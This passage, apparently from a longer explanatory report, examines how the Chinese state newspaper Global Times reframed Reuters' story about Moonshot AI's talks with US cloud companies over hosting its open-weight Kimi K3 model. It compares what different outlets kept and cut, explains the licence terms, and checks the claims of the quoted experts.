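# How Chinese state media framed the US cloud companies' talks over hosting Kimi K3

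## What did Reuters report about Kimi K3, and what is Global Times?

Kimi K3 is a large language model, an AI system that writes text and computer code, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In late August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with the American cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google over the terms on which they could sell access to the model. The news agency Reuters made the talks public on 26 August in *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, an exclusive by Liam Mo in Beijing and Fanny Potkin in Singapore. Five days later the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the same talks in *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), with a headline that went on to describe them as "exposing rift between Washington narrative and market reality". The article relied on Reuters for its facts about the negotiations and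 added the views of Chinese experts.

### Moonshot AI and its model

Yang Zhilin, an AI researcher who trained at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in 2023. In May 2026 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of over $20 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was just over $200 million, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). By early September a further funding round had valued it at $50 billion, and it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, hoping to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Its investors include the technology groups Alibaba and Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned phone operator China Mobile. Alibaba and Tencent also own news outlets, which is relevant when reading the Chinese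 coverage.

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and promised to publish them by 27 July. In *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Lv (2026) reported for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai that the weights were published on 27 July on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. K3 is therefore an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, subject to its licence. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models. Moonshot conceded at launch that K3 still trailed the best model from each of those two companies overall.

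Analysts cited by Reuters expect few customers to take on the cost of running K3 themselves, though in principle its open weights let them do so without a cloud company. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on systems with at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation. Moonshot couldn't serve everyone itself either. It had to pause new sign-ups in the rush after the launch, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a blog analysis from the day the weights came out.

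A cloud company hosts a model by loading the weights onto its own computers and selling customers access. Tencent Tech's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese article on the talks, distinguishes this from reselling. A reseller forwards each request to Moonshot or another operator and earns the difference in price, while a host supplies the chips, keeps the system running and pays for the computation behind every answer. The article counts more than ten companies offering K3, including the American firms Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean. So American customers could already buy access to K3 on computers in the United States before anyone reported talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those three could bring K3 to more big companies, which adopt models mainly through large clouds.

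### Why the clouds had to negotiate

Microsoft, Amazon and Google could download K3 like anyone else, but a clause in the Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot AI published alongside the weights, barred them from selling access to the model without a contract.

The licence first grants broad permission, free of charge, to use, modify and sell copies of the model. Its second clause restricts "Model as a Service" businesses, which give third parties access to a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

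The $20 million threshold applies to total revenue from any source. *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, an earlier Reuters story of 7 August carried by Deccan Chronicle, described the clause as covering anyone who sells the model as a service and generates more than $20 million in annual sales. Readers could easily take that to mean sales of K3, but under the actual wording Amazon exceeds the threshold even with no K3 customers. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that sells models exceeds it.

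The licence also sets no price. The anonymous sources in the 7 August story said that it requires partners to share revenue, but it requires only an agreement and leaves the terms open. The 30% figure comes from people who spoke to reporters and does not appear in the licence. Tencent Tech likewise told Chinese readers that crossing $20 million starts a negotiation and does not trigger an automatic 30% charge.

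Most ordinary users are exempt from these terms, which mainly affect companies that provide K3 to others. The fourth clause exempts internal use, so a bank of any size can run K3 on its own machines for its own staff and owe Moonshot nothing. It also exempts anyone who uses the model through Moonshot's official products or a host that Moonshot has certified.

The requirement was new with K3. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, compared the text with the licence for the earlier Kimi K2, which was the standard permissive MIT licence plus a duty to display the model's name in very large commercial products. The K3 licence keeps a similar duty, adds the clause on hosting businesses, and drops the description "modified MIT". Lv still used the old label the day after the release, a small error that would leave a reader who trusted it unaware of why the cloud companies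 were in talks.

The clause that gave Moonshot a claim on its hosts' revenue also gave American officials a contract to act against. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and export controls specialist, who thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of "information". A signed agreement with payments is much harder to describe that way. The Commerce Department has a rule for blocking transactions with companies from countries the US government classes as foreign adversaries, and a sanctions listing would plainly cover a hosting contract.

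### The report of 26 August

Three unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. They said the discussions were at an early stage and might not lead to an agreement. Moonshot did not respond to questions about the potential deals, and the three American companies declined to comment. One of the sources said the companies had yet to settle how to split the revenue, who would have access to which data, and how to audit the use of tokens, the units of text that cloud companies use to bill for a model.

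The Reuters report is decent evidence that talks were under way and that Moonshot had asked for a certain figure, but it gives no evidence of what the US companies had offered or that any of them had agreed in principle to share revenue. The reporters did not say which side of the talks their sources were on.

The 30% figure has some support from the 7 August story, in which one anonymous source said Moonshot was generally asking its partners for that much, though the same people may be behind both stories. There is firmer evidence of smaller deals. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, disclosed in a July regulatory filing that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot, but didn't give the percentage. Paddy Srinivasan, the chief executive of DigitalOcean, confirmed a commercial agreement but would not discuss its terms. Reuters wrote that a deal with one of the three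 giants "could" be the first big revenue-sharing pact between a Chinese AI firm and a major American cloud company.

The reporters noted that the talks came as American officials were accusing Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model and acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* said that stories about early talks that rely on unnamed sources are the deal stories most likely to end quietly. This one did not quite end that way, since Amazon listed K3 in September.

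### What 30% would mean

If a cloud company earned $10 million from K3 in a year, a 30% share would mean paying Moonshot $3 million and keeping $7 million, from which the company would have to cover chips, electricity and staff. The reported figure was "up to" 30%, so Moonshot's share could be lower. At 15%, it would get $1.5 million.

The $10 million is calculated by counting tokens. A token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one, and customers pay for both the tokens they send and those the model produces. On its own service, Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Recently processed input that is still cached costs 30 cents per million tokens. Fortune lists output prices per million tokens of $50 for Fable, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4, so K3 costs less than its American rival but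 more than its Chinese ones.

If a host charged Moonshot's prices and sold only output, $10 million would correspond to about 667 billion tokens. If its records missed one token in twenty, the base would shrink to $9.5 million and Moonshot would lose $150,000. How the host categorizes the tokens could matter even more, so an auditor would have to check the categories as well as the total. A billion input tokens bring in $3,000 if all are new and $300 if all come from the cache, and Moonshot reports that in coding work more than 90% of the input on its own service comes from the cache.

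This makes auditing difficult because, as The Next Web observed, the cloud company that counts the tokens also pays the revenue share. Tencent Tech adds that the two sides had not settled what would count as revenue, which is harder to define when a cloud company discounts K3 or bundles it with other services.

A separate problem is how much customer data Moonshot could see. When a cloud company hosts K3 on its own machines, customers' prompts don't technically need to go to Moonshot, so the contract would determine the Chinese company's access. The Next Web considers this the provision most likely to determine whether a deal succeeds, because corporate customers will want to know who can see their data before they put anything sensitive through the model.

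### Global Times and the other Chinese outlets

Global Times is a daily tabloid based in Beijing. It is owned by People's Daily Press, which also publishes People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. The Chinese edition started as a weekly in 1993 and built a nationalist readership with its commentary on international affairs. The English edition, intended for foreign readers, started in April 2009 as part of a government campaign to compete with overseas media. Global Times published the K3 article in English, and on the morning of 1 September the English site of People's Daily Online, a company in the same group, reposted it with a credit to the paper.

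People's Daily is a better guide to official positions than Global Times, which is not simply a mouthpiece for the leadership despite the tie between the two papers. The Asia Society, an American organisation that studies the region, does not regard Global Times as an authoritative source on the central leadership's views. Hu Xijin, who edited the paper until December 2021, has said that it prints what party officials think in private but do not say in public. It is also a business, and made a net profit of 24.5 million yuan on revenue of 176 million yuan in 2020. An article in Global Times is good evidence of a line that the party's publishing house is willing to present to foreigners, but weaker evidence of policy.

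Global Times has a poor enough record on accuracy to justify checking its reports. In 2015 the Harvard historian Roderick MacFarquhar called the paper's account of a speech he had given in Beijing a "total fabrication", and in 2016 China's own internet regulator criticised it for fabricating news. These incidents don't show that any given article is wrong, but readers can check the K3 story against the Reuters text.

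Other Chinese outlets vary in how closely they are tied to the party. China Daily, an English-language paper, belongs to the party's Publicity Department, and Xinhua is the state news agency. Chinese state media are the outlets that the state or the party owns or runs, and people who use the term usually have these two in mind, along with People's Daily and Global Times. Yicai is harder to classify. It belongs to the state-owned Shanghai Media Group, but it sells market news to investors and executives, who can lose money if the news is wrong. Its daily work is closer to that of the commercial press, the business and technology outlets that get most of their income from readers and advertisers. LatePost, one of these commercial outlets, broke the news of Moonshot's listing application, as Osawa acknowledged in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Commercial outlets are also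 subject to censorship, even though the party does not own them.

Private owners of news outlets have their own interests. Tencent, which runs Tencent Tech, and Alibaba, which owns the South China Morning Post, are both investors in Moonshot. The Post is a Hong Kong newspaper that many foreigners read for news of Chinese technology. It disclosed its ownership in the company profile on its website, *Alibaba*, and in an April 2026 article about Alibaba. Alibaba is also seeking revenue-sharing agreements with large users of its own new open model, so it would gain if American companies came to accept paying for Chinese open-weight models as normal. These interests are a reason to know who owns the paper, but they don't prove that Alibaba shapes its reporting.

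Outlets working from the same facts can leave readers with different ideas of what happened, depending on how they frame the story. A frame is the selection and emphasis by which a writer leads readers to see what an event is about, who caused it and who is to blame. The Next Web's headline on the K3 talks led with a Chinese company that wants 30% of what American clouds earn, and Tencent Tech's described open-source models as starting to "collect rent overseas". Both headlines are about money, with Moonshot as the one asking for it. The Global Times headline puts the American companies first and places the trouble in Washington.

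## How did the Global Times article turn the report into an argument?

The Global Times article has 21 short paragraphs. Six restate the Reuters report, in places word for word, and contain all the hard information about the talks. The other 15 are opinion and context. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, is the source for six of these, and Liu Gang, chief economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, for two. Three more cite unnamed "analysts" or "Chinese experts", and two cite a Foreign Ministry spokesman. Of the remaining two, one is about a letter from American start-ups, and in the other the paper itself describes a "worsening US crackdown" on Chinese AI.

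The copy on People's Daily Online names two web editors but no reporter, so readers there can't tell who interviewed the experts. Global Times does print such details on its own site. *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026), its report on the July launch, has a byline and a publication time of 3:57 pm.

The borrowed reporting is accurate. Global Times kept "up to" before the 30% and warned in its third paragraph that the talks are at an early stage and may not produce agreements. It repeated the American accusations against Moonshot, including the one about Nvidia chips, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) had left out of its 26 August report, *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026). Global Times changed the original by cutting, rewording and adding material.

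| | Reuters, 26 August | Global Times, 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Moonshot seeks up to 30% of K3 revenue; talks are early and may fail | Same, credited to Reuters |
| Kept | US officials accuse Moonshot of theft and illegal chip purchases; Moonshot rejects the distillation claim | Same, in nearly the same words |
| Dropped | National security concerns and the ban on chip exports | No mention |
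| Dropped | The US companies declined to comment; Moonshot did not respond | No mention |
| Dropped | 30% is in line with Moonshot's terms for other major customers | No mention |
| Dropped | Similar deals with smaller clouds and with Chinasoft | No mention |
| Dropped | Moonshot's planned Hong Kong listing | No mention |
| Dropped | Few customers are likely to run K3 themselves | No mention |
| Changed | Headline: Moonshot in talks over revenue sharing | Headline: US cloud giants in talks to host K3 |
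| Changed | A deal "could mark" the first big pact of its kind | A deal "would be" the first |
| Changed | Talks show cheap Chinese models gaining ground in the US | Talks show a widening rift |
| Added | | Two named experts, unnamed analysts, the start-up letter, the Foreign Ministry statement |

### Which omissions are unusual

Every rewrite of a news agency story leaves things out, so a list of omissions means little until it is compared with what other outlets cut from the same story. Six non-Chinese reports based on the Reuters story allow that comparison.

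Global Times handled several points much as other outlets did. It left out national security, which only two of the six other reports mention. One is Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants*, from India, and the other is a Chinese-language report by Voice of America, the broadcaster funded by the US government, which appears in English as China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Global Times also left out that the companies would not comment, which only The Next Web and a German trade article, *Moonshot Negotiates Revenue Share with Microsoft, Amazon, and Google*, reported. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026), an American trade report, and *Moonshot*, from the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, include neither point. Like Global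 Times, most of the six changed "could mark" to "would be", which hardly matters with "if reached" in the same sentence.

Two of the cuts do stand out. Global Times left out that Moonshot is preparing to sell shares to the public and that K3 is too expensive for most customers to run on their own machines. All six reports include both facts. 凤凰网 had printed them five days earlier, so they were not off limits to Chinese outlets.

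Both facts show what Moonshot needs. Few customers can run its model themselves, so it has to reach them through other companies' computers, and because it is about to list its shares, it wants large foreign partners to show investors. The Next Web wrote that the rapid rise in Moonshot's valuation made such deals "urgent rather than opportunistic". In the Global Times article, Tian mentions that the big clouds would give Moonshot mature sales channels and steady revenue, but presents this as one half of a mutual benefit. The article omits that Moonshot had few other ways to reach large American companies.

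The headline has the same effect. Reuters and all six other outlets made Moonshot the subject of their headlines, saying it "seeks", "wants", "negotiates" or is "in talks", though Il Sole 24 Ore's subheading said the American companies are "considering" an arrangement. Only Global Times led its headline with the American companies, saying they are in talks "to host" the model. The reversal is confined to the headline, since the article's first sentence follows Reuters in making Moonshot the party in talks, but many people who come across a story see only the headline.

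Omitting the sentence about Moonshot's usual terms also makes the American companies look keener than the evidence supports. 字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary published on the same day as the Global Times article, mentions both the earlier Reuters story about the 30% and the licence clause that requires large hosts to negotiate. Without that background, readers of the Global Times article have less reason to question Liu's claim that the companies' willingness to discuss revenue sharing proves the model's "irreplaceable value".

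Global Times weakened its own case by leaving out Moonshot's agreements with smaller clouds. Those agreements were already in force, which makes them better evidence of commercial demand than talks that might fail. Global Times may have cut them for length, or because they made a story about a first less impressive.

### The rift, from headline to last quotation

The article mentions the rift three times, in the headline, the second paragraph and a quotation near the end. The headline attributes the claim to "experts", but the word "exposing" presents the rift as an existing fact that the talks revealed.

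Global Times's rewriting of the Reuters report is easiest to see in its second paragraph. Reuters had interpreted the news in its third paragraph, writing that the talks "highlight" how Chinese models, often far cheaper than Western ones, are gaining traction in the United States "despite national security concerns in Washington". It added that the talks were going ahead despite criticism of Moonshot from senior officials. Global Times used a similar sentence structure, but wrote that the talks "underscore" a widening rift and come "despite persistent US political pressure on Chinese AI firms". It recast the officials' criticism as political pressure and left out both the security concerns and the chip export bans that Reuters said had resulted from them. The word "security" does not appear anywhere in the article. Global Times still reports that US officials accuse Moonshot of acquiring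 Nvidia chips illegally, but a reader who didn't know about the export bans would have to guess what law the company might have broken.

After that, the article doesn't mention the rift for 16 paragraphs, most of which explain why revenue sharing suits both sides, how K3 scored in outside tests and what the negotiators still have to settle. In paragraph 19, Tian sees "a clear rift between political narratives and industrial rationality", the only time a named person makes the claim. Liu discusses only the model's quality, price and appeal, and does not mention Washington. So although the headline refers to "experts" and the second paragraph to "Chinese experts", only one expert makes the claim on the record.

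Tian's quotation may not be about the cloud talks. It begins "This highlights" and directly follows the paragraph about the letter in which the start-ups asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. In that position, "this" refers to the letter. Reporters often cut and reorder interviews, so Tian may have been answering a broader question. But as published, the article supports its headline's claim about the talks with a quotation about the letter.

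Tian's second quotation also drops the condition he set in the first. In the fifth paragraph, he says that if "the talks succeed", American buyers would for the first time cast a vote on the value for money of Chinese models "through real procurement". In paragraph 19, he says the rift "continues to widen amid real market procurement", as though the buying had begun. Smaller American hosts were already selling access to K3 by then, but Global Times doesn't mention them, and its account of the talks describes no purchases.

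Much of the article's persuasive effect comes from its choice of nouns. The headline sets a "narrative" against "reality", the second paragraph sets a "narrative" against "industrial realities", and Tian's version sets "political narratives" against "industrial rationality". Washington's side is a narrative each time. Describing a conflict between a government's security policy and what companies want to buy would let readers ask which should give way. Calling the policy a narrative and the demand reality assumes, without argument, that the policy should.

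On 1 September the Spanish edition of China.org.cn, a state news portal, ran a translation that left the rift out of the headline, *Los gigantes estadounidenses de la nube negocian alojar el Kimi K3* (2026). The headline reports only that the American giants are negotiating to host the model and share revenue. A subheading gives a milder version of the argument, that according to experts the market's value for money runs against Washington's restrictive AI measures. The body still describes the widening gap and calls the accusations unfounded. The portal filed the piece under Opinion, which fairly describes most of its paragraphs, but the English copy on People's Daily Online has no such label.

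### The accusations

Global Times first reports the accusations fairly, in sentences taken almost unchanged from Reuters. But where Reuters wrote that officials "have accused" Moonshot of stealing, Global Times wrote that they "alleged the company of stealing", an ungrammatical phrase that looks as if someone swapped a softer verb into the finished sentence. The article then gives Moonshot's reply, also copied nearly word for word from Reuters but this time without credit. The company rejected suggestions that K3's performance came from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and attributed the performance to original changes in the model's architecture.

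The tone changes in the next paragraph, which begins "It is widely acknowledged" and refers to "the groundless accusations from the US side". Their supposed purposes are to protect the profits of American companies that keep their models closed, to supply public and legal grounds for restrictions, and to preserve those companies' monopoly. The words "analysts said" appear only at the end. The Global Times does not name these analysts, say how many there were, or say who does the acknowledging. Despite the attribution, the paragraph reads as the newspaper's own opinion. It calls the accusations groundless and goes on to discuss motive, but nobody in the article argues that they are groundless.

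The word "groundless" covers both accusations, but up to that point the Global Times had supported it only with Moonshot's denial, which addresses distillation and not the chips.

American officials had made more specific accusations than either article reported. Neither Reuters nor Global Times named Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, who made the accusations in a post on X on 22 July. Voice of America did, in the report that China Money Network translated. Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3, and that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had access to more of them in Thailand. The passages that Voice of America quoted describe the evidence but don't include it, so they don't prove that he was right. But his claims are specific enough to check, and Global Times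 could have started by checking them if it wanted to show that they were groundless.

American AI companies stand to gain if Washington keeps a cheaper rival out of the market, and readers are entitled to bear that in mind, but this motive does not show that the accusation is false. Moonshot also has a business interest in denying the accusation in the months before a share listing that Global Times did not mention.

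The article closes with Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian. He was speaking in July, weeks before anyone had reported the cloud talks, so he was responding to the accusations and not directly to the negotiations. The last sentence, that such actions "will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests", appears without quotation marks or attribution, so the article ends by stating the ministry's position in the paper's own voice. It is also a stock phrase. Asia Times quotes a Chinese embassy using exactly the same words about a US ultimatum to Kazakhstan.

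### How much of the contrast was already there

Journalists with no stake in Beijing's position drew the contrast between Washington's policy and the market before Global Times did. Reuters reported in the third paragraph of its story that Chinese models were gaining ground in America despite the government's concerns. Outlook Business put both halves of the contrast in a single sentence. Il Sole 24 Ore went furthest. By 27 August, before Global Times had published anything about the talks, it was describing "a growing divergence between trade policy and market demand" (in its own machine translation from the Italian), which is very close to a widening rift. The Italian paper made the point in its own voice, while Global Times attributed it to experts. The rift was a reasonable reading of the news as an observation that officials and buyers were pulling in different directions.

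"Market reality" in the Global Times headline suggests a considerably larger shift to Chinese AI than the spending data reported in Fortune show. In *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, Nolan (2026) covered the talks in a short newsletter item that drew no lesson about Washington. The newsletter led with data from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers pay for AI. In July, 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI were paying for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%, and both had risen during the month. Nolan called the change "at least a minor shift". The platforms also carry models that are not Chinese, so 6.1% is a generous measure of demand for Chinese AI.

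The article differs most from the other reports in how it treats Washington. The trade press saw American policy as a reason the deals might never happen. Channel Insider listed it with data access and usage checks as things that could decide the outcome, and warned cloud companies' partners that future restrictions could disrupt their customers. The Next Web judged the politics "considerably harder than the accounting" and thought the result might depend on whether the government would allow such deals at all. In Global Times, Tian's list of difficulties includes data management and token measurement but doesn't mention the US government. The paper reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist, which restricts dealings with the foreign companies named on it, but never says that this could stop the deals. Instead, it uses the threat as an example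 of American hostility and the talks as evidence that the hostility is failing.

Voice of America used the same Reuters facts to present the talks as a new national security worry. It asked whether American technology giants were giving a company under official scrutiny its "global distribution, computing power, and revenue channels". It treated the cloud companies' interest in K3 as a gap in Washington's controls, while Global Times treated it as proof that the controls are out of touch with the market. The companies had declined to tell Reuters anything that would support either reading.

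## Who were the quoted experts, and do their claims hold up?

The cloud companies declined to comment, so Global Times relied on Tian Feng and Liu Gang to explain what the talks meant. Both men have followed the Chinese AI industry for years. Nothing in the article suggests that either had seen draft terms or spoken to the negotiators, so they were commenting on a news report. Readers can check most of what they said against public evidence.

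### Tian Feng

Tian was the founding dean of Alibaba Cloud's research institute and later of SenseTime's, according to *Mr. Feng TIAN*, a speaker biography on a Chinese University of Hong Kong conference site. He has published 11 books, including *Cloud Strategy*. His background makes him a sensible person to ask why a cloud company might agree to share revenue.

SenseTime is a leading Chinese AI company, best known for facial recognition, that the computer scientist Tang Xiao'ou founded in 2014, as AFP's *AI scientist, founder of China's SenseTime suddenly dies* (2023) recounts. The US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in October 2019, accusing it of taking part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and in December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime has rejected the accusations. *新一代人工智能白皮书（2020年）* (李, 田 and colleagues,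 2021), a white paper whose drafting Tian helped to lead, gives his title as dean of the SenseTime institute, so he worked for the company while it was under the kind of sanction that Scott Bessent was threatening to impose on Moonshot. Global Times didn't mention this history, which gives Tian some experience of the subject and possibly a grievance.

The paper also identified him by a job he had left almost a year and a half earlier, if not before. Tian (2025) signed *AI tech hub shifts East*, a March 2025 opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, as "former dean". By early 2026 he was running 快思慢想研究院, roughly the "Fast and Slow Thinking Institute".

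Tian's other ties are more relevant to the story. Biographies from CUHK and SingCham Shanghai, a Singaporean business group, list him as a core expert of a Xinhua think tank and of the AI research institute at People's Daily Online. People's Daily Online is a sister company of Global Times and reposted the K3 article. Both biographies date from his SenseTime years, so the posts may have lapsed. Alibaba, his former employer, is an investor in Moonshot, though there is no sign that Tian has a stake. These ties don't make his arguments wrong, but a reader who took him for an independent industry voice would have wanted to know about them.

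### Liu Gang

Liu is an academic economist. He earned his doctorate at Renmin University in 2001, joined Nankai University in Tianjin that year and has been a professor there since 2005, according to *Liu Gang*, a profile on a website of the UN Industrial Development Organization. He is chief economist at the institute usually abbreviated as CINGAI, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Tianjin city government set up in 2017. Its work includes advising governments on policy.

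UNIDO's *Artificial intelligence industry research and policy analysis* (2025) lists reports on the Chinese AI industry that Liu produced for the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin from 2018 to 2024. One of them, *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, acknowledges funding from Tianjin's science bureau and the Academy of Engineering, and its summary begins with the claim that China leads the world in developing the AI industry. The research behind it is more careful. Liu and colleagues mapped the business and technical ties of 2,200 Chinese AI companies and counted Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Qualcomm and Nvidia as important parts of the Chinese industry's innovation network. Liu specializes in how the Chinese AI industry grew, and his published work has less bearing on how American cloud companies choose their products.

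Global Times had quoted him before, in *China's AI applications see faster integration with real economy* (2022), a report on the Tianjin congress in which he said that China was "becoming a global tech power at an accelerating pace". In July 2026, six weeks before the K3 article, Lin and Chen (2026) interviewed his institute's executive president, Gong Ke, for the newspaper in *From digital to embodied intelligence*. The institute reposted the interview on its site as *环球时报英文版专访龚克教授* (CINGAI, 2026). Newspapers ordinarily return to sources they have used before, but an institute with official founders and a record of optimism about Chinese AI was unlikely to provide a sceptic.

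### Would a deal have been a first?

Tian said that a successful deal would be the first time a Chinese language model entered mainstream American commercial channels "as a rule-setter", and the first time American businesses judged the value for money of Chinese models by buying them. When he said this, Amazon had been selling access to Chinese models for well over a year, including DeepSeek-R1 since March 2025.

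Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service pay to use models that Amazon runs on its own computers. SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds fully managed AI models* (2025) reported that Bedrock had added the first group in the table below, and Amazon announced the next two itself.

| Date | Platform | Chinese models added |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | Amazon Bedrock | Four Qwen3 models from Alibaba; DeepSeek-V3.1 |
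| 2 December 2025 | Amazon Bedrock | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking; MiniMax M2; two more Qwen3 models |
| 10 February 2026 | Amazon Bedrock | Kimi K2.5; DeepSeek V3.2; MiniMax M2.1; GLM 4.7 and GLM 4.7 Flash from Z.ai; Qwen3 Coder Next |
| By 30 July 2026 | Microsoft Foundry, through Fireworks AI | Kimi K3 |

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) lists the December batch, which included four Chinese models alongside models from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the French company Mistral. All six models in the February batch were Chinese, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) advertised them as the most capable open-weight models available, with "significantly lower inference costs" (the costs of running a trained model). Amazon was therefore already telling customers that Chinese models were good value more than six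 months before Tian predicted that American buyers might soon discover this.

Microsoft's customers could even get K3 itself four weeks before Reuters reported the talks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft handled purchasing, billing and user accounts, while Fireworks supplied the computing and the software that ran the model. Under the deal Reuters described, Microsoft itself would host K3. That would be a real change for Microsoft, but its business customers could already order K3 from it.

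American companies were also using Moonshot's earlier models. Fortune reported in July that Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, had used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, had used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model. Fortune didn't report what any of them paid, or whom. Companies can run open-weight models without buying access, so these cases are clearer evidence of use than of purchase. But together with the paid services on Amazon and Microsoft, they show that Tian's second claim, that American business had yet to cast its first vote, is wrong.

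His first claim holds up better, provided that it rests entirely on the words "as a rule-setter". The licence for the original Kimi K2 let even the largest cloud companies offer it without paying Moonshot, and Amazon mentioned no payment when it announced later K2 versions. If Amazon, Microsoft or Google gave Moonshot a percentage of its K3 sales, a Chinese developer would have obtained a share of revenue from a giant American cloud, which listing alone had not required. Reuters thought this could be the first big deal of its kind, and no earlier Bedrock listing contradicts that. DigitalOcean's agreement with Moonshot is a smaller precedent.

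Even so, "rule-setter" overstates Moonshot's position at the end of August. Moonshot had set one rule, that large hosts must negotiate. The percentage, the handling of data and the counting of tokens were still unsettled, and the cloud companies had rules of their own. According to SiliconANGLE, Amazon's existing policy was not to share customers' prompts or a model's responses with the model's developer, so Moonshot would have needed an exception if it wanted that data. Amazon listed K3 in September, but the listing alone doesn't show who set the terms.

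### Does willingness to negotiate prove "irreplaceable value"?

Liu argued that the three big clouds screen models very strictly, and that their willingness to discuss a revenue share instead of a simple purchase proved that K3 had irreplaceable value. He gave no evidence about the screening. Shaown Nandi, a technology director at AWS, gave SiliconANGLE a different account of how Amazon picks models. He said Amazon listens to customers, looks at usage and makes educated guesses, and he described being "constantly under pressure to add more models". AWS offered hundreds of models by then. It could still have checked the security of each one strictly, but with so many available, being included was a weak sign of exceptional quality.

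The inference about revenue sharing has a more serious problem, because Liu treated the form of the deal as the cloud companies' choice. The K3 licence obliged them to reach some agreement with Moonshot if they wanted to sell access. They could have asked for a flat fee, and perhaps they did, but according to Reuters's sources, Moonshot wanted a percentage. By entering talks, the three companies showed that they thought hosting K3 might be worth something to them, and Global Times was entitled to report this as evidence of commercial interest.

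Whether K3 is irreplaceable depends on what customers would do without it. The share of revenue that a cloud company agrees to pay Moonshot would be much better evidence of this than the talks are. Suppose K3 would bring a company $10 million a year and cost $5 million to run, while without K3 the same customers would spend $6 million on another open-weight model that costs $3 million to run and carries no revenue share. The company would make $3 million without K3, so it should pay Moonshot no more than $2 million, or 20%. If those customers would otherwise have spent nothing, it could pay up to 50%. These figures are invented, but for any host, the easier a model is to replace, the less its developer can charge. The companies had not agreed on a percentage when Liu spoke.

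Customers also had plenty of alternatives to K3. Amazon advertises Bedrock as a place where customers can "evaluate, switch, and adopt new models" without rewriting their software. TechNode noted that the version of K3 on Microsoft's platform used the same programming interface as OpenAI's models. Programmers can therefore move to K3 with few changes, which supports Liu's remark that it fits well into the tools developers already use, but they can also switch away from it just as easily.

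Tian's earlier forecast fits poorly with the article's enthusiasm. In *田丰:马斯克未来启示,“十五五”AI新趋势与新动能*, a set of written answers to a large company, he predicted that by 2030 customers would stop choosing models directly. They would give a task to a cloud platform, which would select and combine models, and the models would become like "transistors in a chip". If Tian is right, the cloud companies will decide which models are used, and very few models will be irreplaceable.

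### How good and how cheap was K3?

On performance, Tian said K3 was "comparable to top-tier closed-source US AI models". Independent evaluations supported his claim, and Global Times reported them, citing Reuters. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis found K3 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, particularly in complex, multi-step tasks. Arena, which has people compare models' work without knowing which model produced it, ranked K3 first for building web interfaces.

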